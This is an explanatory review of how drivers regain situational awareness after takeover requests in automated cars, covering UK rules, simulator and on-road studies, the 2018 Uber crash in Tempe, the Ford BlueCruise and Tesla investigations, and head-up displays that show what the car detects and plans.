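The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes what happens when the car requests a takeover. The car alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration and pauses anything showing on its own screens. The driver then has 10 seconds to take control before the car brings itself to a safe stop. If the car can predict a handover, for instance at a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to be able to stop before that point. Whenever the system is on, the car must also show a symbol visible in the driver's peripheral vision.

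British rules call the person behind the wheel a "user in charge", a category that the Law Commissions proposed in 2022 and Parliament adopted in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While the system is on, the user in charge is not the driver and is not responsible for steering or braking. They must still be qualified and fit to drive, because a takeover request makes them the driver again. The department's account of the rules does not mention a duty to tell the user why the system made the request.

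### Eight driving assessors in traffic jams

In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took professional driving assessors into real traffic jams on Dutch roads. The final analysis included eight assessors, who trained new examiners at the organisation that runs the Dutch driving test. The researchers chose experts to learn what an examiner should expect of a candidate who uses SAE Level 3 automation.

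Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition, at a dummy steering wheel that copied the movements of the real one. A television showed the view through the windscreen, and two smaller screens served as side mirrors. A hidden professional driver drove the car throughout and imitated the automation when it was on. When the car slowed to 60 km/h or less in a traffic jam, the assessor could switch the system on by pressing two buttons on the wheel. An orange screen with a sound meant a non-urgent takeover request, and a red one meant an urgent one.

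The sessions lasted 73 minutes on average and included 54 orange and 34 red requests in total, or one every six or seven minutes. The assessors thought aloud throughout. To "take over", they pressed the two buttons again, and the hidden driver then drove normally. The study therefore shows what the assessors were thinking but not how well they would have driven.

The analysis of their comments produced five themes.

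| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking the surroundings at once | One assessor checked all the mirrors in case sudden braking surprised someone close behind |
| Knowing the reason for the request | Several looked for a cause and could not find one |
| Taking over without a request | One took control because the car had left a large gap that might puzzle other drivers |
| Continuing to supervise | One kept gathering the information a driver would need |
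| Handling the buttons and knowing the mode | One pressed the buttons too soon, and the system did not seem to react |

A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drew the themes from the transcripts, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. Three other models given the same prompt produced between four and eight broadly similar themes. However, the models were asked for "human requirements during transitions of control", which may have led them to describe habits and preferences as needs. The paper also doesn't give the number of assessors who expressed each theme.

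### Looking for a reason

The paper quotes four of the eight assessors wondering why they had received a takeover request. One ruled out the car's speed, found no other explanation and took over anyway. Another suspected a motorcyclist, and a third guessed it was traffic lights. The fourth described immediately looking for the cause and asking, "What am I doing wrong?"

The reason for a takeover request affects what the driver should do first. If the car has detected a hazard, the driver should look for it and may have to brake. If the car has only reached the end of the stretch of road where the system may operate, the driver can continue at the same speed. A driver who doesn't know the reason has to allow for a hazard, and may spend the first few seconds searching for one that isn't there instead of checking the lanes on either side.

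Some of the takeover requests had no cause, because the experimenters could issue them at random to imitate unexpected events. The paper does not report how often they did this. In a real car, a request always has a cause, although the driver may be unable to see it, as with a dirty sensor. The study is good evidence that experts look for a cause, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often drivers would fail to find one.

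One assessor's hands went to the buttons "automatically" when the screen turned red, perhaps before the assessor was fully prepared to take over. In a real takeover, that reflex would put an unprepared driver in control of the car.

### Supervising when no supervision is required

Almost all the assessors kept watching the road, although the researchers had told them they could look away. One said that "Hands-off, brain-off" did not work for them. The assessors also took back control 43 times without a request, about once for every two requests. Some did so to keep up with the traffic or to move over in good time.

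The way the researchers ran the study encouraged this behaviour. Assessors had to think aloud about the drive, so they could hardly ignore the road. One quotation given as evidence of continued supervision is just "Yes", in reply to an experimenter who asked whether the assessor still liked to check the mirrors. Many of the unrequested takeovers happened in sessions where the experimenters had let a large gap open up ahead. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also suggest that when requests are this frequent, watching the road constantly may take less effort than repeatedly switching attention back to it.

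The assessors did not consider themselves typical drivers. One attributed their own alertness to "professional deformation", and another expected ordinary drivers to check the mirrors less often.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 ordinary drivers make the same half-hour commute in a Nottingham simulator on five consecutive days, with SAE Level 3 automation for about 20 minutes of each drive. Participants could bring whatever they liked to pass the time, and more than 80 per cent used a phone. They looked at the road for about a third of the automated drive on Monday and less than a fifth by Friday. Over the same week, their ratings of their own understanding of the situation rose, apart from a dip on the day of an emergency takeover request. Large and colleagues think the participants were probably becoming more familiar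 with the car rather than more aware of the traffic.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that driving tests should assess the skills their experts showed, and that drivers should prove they can supervise before they are allowed to stop. They compare this to pilots, who must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots. It seems reasonable to test whether a candidate checks the mirrors after a takeover request and looks for its cause. Testing continuous supervision is harder to justify, because the rules let the user stop watching, which is the main benefit of an SAE Level 3 car. A Dutch driving test also lasts only about 30 minutes, so it could not show whether a candidate would stay alert on a long journey.

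### How soon drivers take the wheel

The Department for Transport's report describes an experiment with 97 people in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Each person experienced eight automated motorway drives of two to four minutes. During most drives they had an activity, such as reading a magazine, doing a puzzle or playing Tetris on a phone. Each drive ended in a takeover request, and the researchers allowed 30 seconds for the response without mentioning the 10-second rule.

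The average takeover time ranged from 3.1 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do to 5.3 seconds for those playing Tetris. Individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds, so the averages were well within the time the rule allows, but some drivers took longer. Some drivers may have been looking around before they took control, so a slow response was not necessarily a bad one.

A quick response was not necessarily safe either, because many drivers took over before they had finished what they were doing. At UCL, 88 per cent of the Tetris players had not fully put the game away when they started to drive, compared with 17 per cent at Loughborough. The takeover procedure may explain much of this difference. UCL drivers took over by moving the wheel or pressing a pedal, but Loughborough drivers had to say "Ready to drive", which may have prompted them to put the phone away first.

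From the request until the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, participants looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second and at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five participants never looked at either mirror in any drive. Neither traffic scenario required a lane change, so drivers could manage without the mirrors, but they would have known little about the next lane if they had needed to swerve.

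The researchers also tried to measure comprehension by timing how soon drivers reached a suitable speed, but the results are hard to use. On the approach to roadworks, the averages were 14 to 19 seconds at UCL and 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough, and timing started near the speed limit sign rather than at the takeover request. In the other scenario, a traffic jam cleared and drivers had to speed up from 37 to 45 mph, which takes a few seconds even for a driver who understands immediately what to do.

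### How soon drivers know what is around them

Experiments at Delft University of Technology measured the growth of awareness more directly. In one, described in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020), 34 people watched animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds, then rebuilt the scene from above by placing each car and marking whether it was faster or slower than their own. Their knowledge of the number of cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that people need about 7 seconds to know the number and positions of the cars, and up to 20 seconds to know their relative speeds as well. Knowing positions is mainly a matter of perception, but a driver needs relative speeds for projection, such as foreseeing that a car behind will soon be alongside.

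In a later experiment, 32 people watched similar clips and then chose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. In some clips, a car ahead had stopped in their lane. After watching for 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 per cent of the time when there was one. Extra viewing time did little to improve decisions about the hazard, presumably because the cars blocking the other lanes became a threat only at the end of the clip.

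A hazard could also narrow what people looked at. At the end of the one-second clips, 48 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when the road was clear, but only 10 per cent were when a stopped car was ahead. In an emergency, drivers may therefore have to choose a lane while knowing less about the traffic behind them.

Combining the takeover times and the awareness times gives a rough timeline. Suppose a driver is travelling at 100 km/h, the speed in the Delft clips, while playing a game on a phone, and looks up one second after the request. They take the wheel after 4.6 seconds, the UCL average for that activity.

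| Time after the request | Distance covered | What the driver does | What the driver probably knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Hears the alert | That they have to take over |
| 1 s | 28 m | Looks up | Nothing yet about the traffic |
| 2 s | 56 m | Looks ahead | The gist of the scene, such as a busy motorway |
| 4.6 s | 128 m | Takes the wheel | Where some of the nearest cars are |
| 8 s | 222 m | Drives | How many cars there are and where |
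| 10 s | 278 m | Drives (the time allowed has run out) | The speeds of some of them |
| 21 s | 583 m | Drives | Which cars are faster or slower, and so where they will soon be |

If the driver looks up at time *e*, takes the wheel at time *h* and needs *s* seconds of looking to know something, they drive without that knowledge for

*e* + *s* − *h*

seconds. For the positions of the other cars this is 1 + 7 − 4.6 = 3.4 seconds, or 94 metres. For their relative speeds it is 1 + 20 − 4.6 = 16.4 seconds, or 456 metres. A driver who used the whole 10 seconds before taking control would already know the positions, but would still need another 11 seconds for the speeds.

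The table has no row for understanding why the car issued the request. A driver who can see a roadworks sign may understand within a second or two, but if a sensor has failed, the driver may never find out.

These figures come from different experiments, and a real driver could be faster or slower. The Delft participants were looking from the start at a screen that showed all the mirrors, and they had no phone to put down. But they also had to remember every car, whereas a driver who only needs to stay in lane can manage for a while by watching the car in front. Results from real roads also show that recovery takes longer than the takeover itself. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving.

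### What longer notice can do

Drivers in the Nottingham simulator normally received a warning 60 seconds before the handover and a takeover request 10 seconds before it. On the first day, the average driver still drifted more than two metres to the left after taking over and was partly outside the lane 10 seconds later. By the fourth and fifth days, the average driver stayed in the lane. The improvement may partly reflect practice with the simulator's steering, which the researchers could not rule out because they did not compare these drivers with people who had driven manually all week.

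On the fourth day, the request came without the 60-second warning. Half of the groups received a message to "check for hazards" before the instruction to take control, along with a countdown. In these groups, 36 per cent of drivers checked the side mirrors. Among drivers who were told only to resume control, 4 per cent checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right. Most drivers did not follow the advice to check for hazards, and it did not clearly improve steering.

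Lu describes another approach, in which the car asks the driver to watch the road when they might have to take over. In a simulator, 41 drivers received such an alert 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing. If people were crossing, a takeover request followed 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. The drivers looked at the road after the alert and handled the takeover better than with the takeover request alone. This works where a map shows that trouble is likely, but it cannot help with a sudden fault. Drivers might also begin to ignore the alert if nothing happened at most crossings.

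### Two sets of duties in one car

A car that offers SAE Level 3 automation may also offer Level 2, so the driver has to know which duties apply at any moment. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers who switched between the two levels on a city motorway in Gothenburg. They drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes. They had to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 2 but not at Level 3, when a researcher hidden in the back drove the car.

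Five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel at SAE Level 2. Some may have thought they were using SAE Level 3, but others held their hands close to the wheel as if testing the system. Kim and colleagues also suggest that driving at SAE Level 3 may have raised drivers' trust, so that they let go out of habit even though they knew the mode had changed. Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel at SAE Level 3, which is harmless and may only show that they did not trust the car. Hand position is therefore weak evidence of confusion unless the researcher also asks what the driver believed.

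Drivers' comments after a takeover request are clearer evidence. Three drivers were unsure which mode the car was in after the first request. Two of them had expected it to return to SAE Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had returned to fully manual driving. A driver who makes this mistake may wait for the car to steer through the next bend, and the car would give no warning because nothing has failed.

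All three cases occurred at the first request, so drivers may learn quickly. But an owner's first request could come on a busy road with no researcher in the car. Other mistakes continued. Three drivers repeatedly switched off the SAE Level 2 system by pressing a pedal and did not understand why it had stopped. Drivers tried 19 times to switch on SAE Level 3 where it was unavailable. The paper gives the number of drivers who did this as four in its text and 15 in its table.

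Clearer displays might prevent some of these errors. At SAE Level 2, drivers took their hands off the wheel four times with a display that showed a large picture of hands on a wheel, and seven times with one that used a small icon. These counts are too small to be strong evidence. Kim and colleagues doubt that displays can solve the whole problem and recommend consistent rules for which mode follows which. They also cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), in which people who switched between the two levels made more mode errors than people who used only SAE Level 2.

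### SAE Level 3 cars on the market

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold SAE Level 3 systems, called Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot. By spring 2026, several carmakers had pulled back from SAE Level 3. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite press reports from February 2026 that Mercedes had changed its approach in the new S-Class and BMW had dropped SAE Level 3 from the updated 7 Series. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its SAE Level 3 programme. The carmakers blamed low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Some described the pause as temporary and planned to bring back SAE Level 3 or move directly to SAE Level 4, where the car does not depend on a person to take over.

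It is unclear which SAE Level 3 cars, if any, private buyers could still order at the end of 2026. Mercedes, at least, was promoting supervised automation by then. In November, DeMattia reported in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the company's new system can drive door to door in a city but is SAE Level 2 and requires hands on the wheel. A separate hands-free system for motorways, which DeMattia compares to General Motors' Super Cruise, is due in the United States in spring 2027 and will work at up to 85 mph. A Mercedes owner who moves from Drive Pilot to the new city system will be able to use automation on many more streets but will have to watch the road again.

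## The 2018 Tempe crash and later crashes under supervised automation

Uber's self-driving test cars drove themselves on routes the company had mapped in advance. Much like the driver of an SAE Level 2 car, the operator behind the wheel had to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The operator looked up about a second before the car hit her.

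The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's sensor logs with video from a camera that faced the operator. The table uses both. The distances of 107 and 74 metres come from the investigators, and the others are rough estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Before impact | Distance | What the software classified Herzberg as | What it predicted or planned | Operator |
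|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down since about 6 s |
| 5.2 s | 99 m | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the path | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | 79 m | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the path | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 51 m | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
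| 2.6 s | 49 m | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the path | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | 47 m | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the path; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Bicycle | In the path; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
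| 0.02 s | Under 1 m | Bicycle | Automation switches off | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

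By the time the software placed her in the car's path, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance it had to brake at

*a* = 19.3² / (2 × 22) = 8.5 metres per second squared

and Uber had capped automatic braking at 7. Uber had also programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second, in case the danger was a false alarm or the operator took over. No alert told the operator that this second had begun. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and in that case the design allowed only an alert and a gradual slowdown.

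Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

### What an attentive operator could have seen

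Footage from the car's forward cameras, which shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, makes the road look darker than it was. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this is a generous estimate of how far away the operator could have seen Herzberg. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the operator's view from 5.6 seconds before the impact. It also accepted that the car was then still in a bend, where even attentive drivers tend to look only at the lanes ahead of them. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was entering the next lane.

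According to the NTSB, full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time. This limit seems a little strict. It appears to come from subtracting the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. But a car that brakes to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its initial speed in the same time. At 20 metres per second, full braking takes about 22 metres, which leaves 52 of the 74 metres, or 2.6 seconds, for the driver to respond.

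The car's own behaviour would not have warned the operator any sooner. It stayed in its lane at just under the 45 mph speed limit, and no alert sounded until a fifth of a second before the impact. The tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's progress along it. The car slowed slightly, from 44.8 to 43.2 mph, but only to prepare for a right turn at the next junction. An operator who had seen Herzberg might have thought the car was responding to her.

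The car did not brake for Herzberg when it should have, and only someone who knew she was there could have noticed. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would have begun about 67 metres from her, so the car's movement looked normal until then. An operator who watched only the speedometer and steering wheel, however closely, would not have known there was anything to brake for.

In Endsley's terms, the operator failed at perception because she was not monitoring the road, which left her about a second for comprehension and projection. It is impossible to tell from the record whether she would have braked at once if she had been watching, or waited for the car to act, as many drivers did on the Swedish test track. But looking away for several seconds also depends on a projection that the road will stay clear or that the car will cope.

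The operator could respond to a failure when the car warned her of it. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is a drop in how closely people monitor a system after they have found it reliable. It can carry over from one trip to the next, unlike the vigilance decrement, which builds up during a single period of monitoring. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting automation failures when those failures were rare, so improving a system's reliability can make its supervisor less effective.

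The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for almost 11 minutes, or 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Her streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip.

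Seventy-three trips without a crash give little reason for confidence. The same 1 / (*n* + 2) rule used for the Swedish drivers gives a 1 in 75 chance of a crash on the next trip. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, but that record doesn't show that the software was safe, because the operators may have prevented crashes it would have caused.

The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. This is plausible but not established, because complacency implies that her monitoring had declined, and the NTSB analysed her glances on only one trip. She might have behaved the same way from her first week alone in the car, because the job was dull or because nobody was checking. Earlier video from the same camera could have shown whether her monitoring had declined, but investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed any video of her.

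Car owners and volunteers who are not employed to supervise a car show similar behaviour. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* (2018) describes a study in which Victoria Banks, Alexander Eriksson and colleagues filmed people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads with Autopilot on. They concluded that the drivers had too little support in their new role as monitors, and that their behaviour suggested complacency and excessive trust. The researchers sorted the behaviour into themes, so the study shows what drivers do but not how often drivers in general do it. They also inferred trust from behaviour, so they could not distinguish a driver who trusts the car from one who is bored.

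### The operator or the employer

The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which does not assign legal blame, begins with the operator, who failed to monitor the road because of her phone. It then lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also mentions Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

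Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had told investigators she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at work messages on a second phone and only listening to the show.

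The case against Vasquez is that she knew the rules and had been trained to follow them. Uber banned phone use and told operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Its three-week course included exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Research on vigilance explains why people miss things even when they are trying to watch, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who chose to look elsewhere.

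The case against Uber is that it relied on operators to do a job that people do badly, and then removed most of the help. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one to run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber rarely looked at the videos of its operators, yet in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule. An operator could drive for four and a half hours before a compulsory break, whereas hazard detection in Greenlee's simulator fell within 40 minutes. Streetsblog reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' task would be.

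A second person might have helped considerably. If two people each look away for 34 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away for only

0.34 × 0.34 = 12 per cent

of it. The real benefit is harder to estimate, because the second operator had a laptop to attend to. But a colleague in the next seat would probably also have discouraged the television show.

Vasquez's choice to look away does not excuse Uber's design. Uber had caught 18 operators with their phones, so it knew that some of the others would not be watching. Yet its software held back the brakes for a second, during which the operator was the only protection. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a monitor that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less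 severe. These changes guard against future lapses directly, while punishing Vasquez does so only by deterrence.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

In March 2026, the NTSB reported on two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free SAE Level 2 system. Both happened at night in early 2024, when Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered.

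In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit motorway. The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to it for about 12 seconds, but he was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera recorded his gaze for the last five seconds before the crash. The distances are calculated from the car's speed of 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second.

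| Before impact | Driver's gaze | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Screen | 167 to 120 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 120 to 107 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Screen | 107 to 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 53 to 40 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Screen | 40 to 7 m |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Road | 7 to 0 m |

Full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 70 metres from this speed. Only the driver's first look at the road, which lasted 0.4 seconds, came early enough for him to stop. At that distance the Honda's image was growing by only about 0.3 degrees per second, which makes a stationary car hard to tell from a moving one. The driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He mostly failed to look, and when he did look, he may also have failed to understand that the Honda was not moving.

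The car had warned the driver to watch the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. Yet the monitoring system classified him as attentive in the final five seconds, because a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted its five-second timer.

It is less clear what he expected the car to do. The NTSB attributes his inattention to overreliance on the automation, and says that he understood its functions and limits. But the owner's manual did not mention that above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to prevent the car from braking for signs and bridges. A driver who knew the whole manual could therefore still have expected the car to slow down for the Honda.

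In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one, and two people died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. The car's driver-monitoring camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a still image from it shows her holding what looks like a phone. Investigators had a volunteer look at a phone held above the steering wheel of a similar Ford, and the system recorded the volunteer as watching the road.

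The record therefore does not show which level failed in Philadelphia. The driver may have been reading her phone, as the NTSB thinks likely, and may never have seen the cars. She may have looked at them but been too drunk to understand that they were stationary, or she may have expected the Ford to brake. She may also have had less than the five seconds that the shape of the road allowed, because another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have hidden them from her. The Ford had saved only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, too little to show whether it did.

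Newsday reported in March 2026 that the Philadelphia driver was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because Ford had told investigators that it would not expect its emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The cars' failure to brake therefore reflected an expected limit of the system rather than a malfunction.

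The NTSB wants Ford to add up a driver's short glances away over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction. It also wants BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on, and to restrict speeding more tightly. At the time of the crashes, drivers could set a speed 20 mph above the limit. WardsAuto reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

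### Tesla's supervised driving system

The NTSB had named inattention due to overreliance on automation as a probable cause in each of its earlier investigations of SAE Level 2 crashes. The clearest case is the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla steered out of its lane and hit a motorway barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone. The car's error was a wrong action, but the driver had little chance of noticing it because he was playing the game.

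NHTSA examined many more Autopilot crashes in an investigation it closed in April 2024. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. An attentive driver would usually have had time to respond. The figures do not show how many drivers were looking elsewhere and how many saw the hazard and waited for the car to brake.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust involving Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's SAE Level 2 system for city streets and motorways. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In such conditions the driver may be unable to see the hazard either, an error Endsley classifies as data not available or hard to detect.

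Another investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, began with 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws, such as by running red lights or turning into oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation is not a finding of a defect, and one of NHTSA's aims was to establish whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. Many of the reports were complaints from drivers, who must have noticed the error at some point. Drivers who never noticed an error are missing from the complaints, so the reports cannot be used to calculate how often drivers detect errors. Some of the drivers who complained said that the car gave no indication of what it would do as it approached a red light. They had perceived the light and understood what it required, but had no reliable way to project whether the car would stop.

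## Displays that show what the car detects and plans

A driver could judge more easily whether a car was going to stop at a red light if the car showed its plan. Some augmented-reality head-up displays project images onto the windscreen so that the images seem to lie on the road or around other vehicles. They can draw a box around each object the car has detected, or a line along the car's planned path.

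In a silent failure, the display relies on the same software that made the mistake, so if the car has not detected a pedestrian, the display cannot show one. Drivers may still learn something from what the display leaves out or gets wrong, and a recent experiment tested whether they do.

### Boxes, a green line, or both

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise a simulated SAE Level 2 car on a loop through a town, using a moving simulator in Guangzhou. The participants were 23 to 42 years old and were already familiar with driver assistance. They were split into four groups of twelve. The first group had no aid. The second saw labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected, coloured blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. The third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for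 the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin. The fourth saw both the boxes and the line. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three of them, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first: a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and traffic crossed from behind trees at a junction. Drivers could see the hazard, or the object hiding it, for 8 to 15 seconds.

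When the car was working normally, the boxes on the display matched the scene and the line showing the planned path avoided the hazards. In a failure, the hazard had no box, the line ran through it, or both. A missing box means the car has probably not detected the object. A line through a pedestrian means the car will hit them unless its plan changes. A driver who sees both can also work out the cause: the car is probably heading for the pedestrian because it has not detected them.

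The line can reveal an omission before the car's movements do. At 50 km/h, gentle braking for a pedestrian starts about 32 metres away. A line covering the next three seconds is 42 metres long, and one covering five seconds is 69 metres. If the car has no plan to brake, the tip of the line reaches the pedestrian when the car is still 42 or 69 metres away, about 8 metres beyond where the line would end if the car planned to brake gently. The driver therefore gains between 0.7 and 2.7 seconds, provided that they notice an 8-metre difference in a line drawn on a distant stretch of road.

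Both displays are less helpful when a hazard is hidden. Users wouldn't expect a box around a person who is still behind a van, so a missing box doesn't reveal a problem. The line showing the car's planned path past the van also looks much the same whether or not the car has allowed for someone stepping out.

### Who took over

Drivers took over in 186 (85 per cent) of the 218 events for which Wang and colleagues give an outcome. In their statistical model, the odds of a takeover at night were about a fifteenth of those by day, and the odds for a hidden hazard were about a ninth of those for a visible one. For example, a driver with a 95 per cent chance of taking over for a visible hazard by day would have a 56 per cent chance if it were night, or 67 per cent if the hazard were hidden. Drivers also took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden.

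The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but it did affect their ratings. On a scale of 1 to 7, drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path. The planned path alone raised trust by 15.5 points and the combined display raised it by 20.8, on a scale where the average was 45.7.

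With 48 drivers and six failures each, there should be 288 events, but Wang and colleagues report 218 and do not account for the other 70. Their counts of muscle activity also add up to 218, so they may have dropped events with poor recordings. But several of their regressions have 238 or 239 residual degrees of freedom, which can never exceed the number of observations. These values closely match the full design (288 − 48 − 1 = 239), so different analyses may use different sets of events. If drivers took over in all 70 missing events, the true takeover rate was 89 per cent, and if they took over in none, it was 65 per cent.

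The researchers also counted a takeover as a success as soon as the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. The simulator paused at that point, so the study did not test whether the driver would have avoided a crash. On average, drivers reacted with 1.1 seconds to spare. The paper does not give the car's speed, but at 50 km/h a car 1.1 seconds from a pedestrian is 15 metres away and needs 12 metres to stop under full braking. Many of the later takeovers would probably have ended in a collision.

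The researchers counted a takeover away from any hazard as an error and let the drive continue, but they do not report how often this happened. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether a display made drivers better at spotting failures or only more willing to take over. All the drivers had also practised on a silent failure with their own display beforehand, so they knew what a failure looked like and had reason to expect more.

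### What the path analysis supports

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays worked by raising awareness, which in turn led drivers to take over. They tested this with a path analysis, which splits the effect of a display into two parts. The indirect part is the effect of the display on rated awareness multiplied by the effect of rated awareness on takeovers. For the boxes it is

0.840 × 0.512 = 0.430

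The direct part is the effect of the display that remains after the analysis accounts for rated awareness. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect parts. The paper does not report the totals, but they can be calculated from its published estimates.

| Display, compared with none | Through rated awareness | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
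| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

In this model, the boxes' estimated total effect of 0.44 would raise a driver's chance of taking over from 80 per cent to about 90, which would be a worthwhile gain. The planned path's estimated total effect is zero because its two parts cancel out. These totals are very uncertain, since each direct effect could be 0.6 to 0.7 higher or lower. The paper also does not report the number of takeovers with each display, which would be the simplest evidence.

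All three indirect effects were statistically significant, but none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with "full mediation", meaning that the displays helped only by improving drivers' awareness. With twelve drivers per display, however, the experiment could reliably detect only a large direct effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

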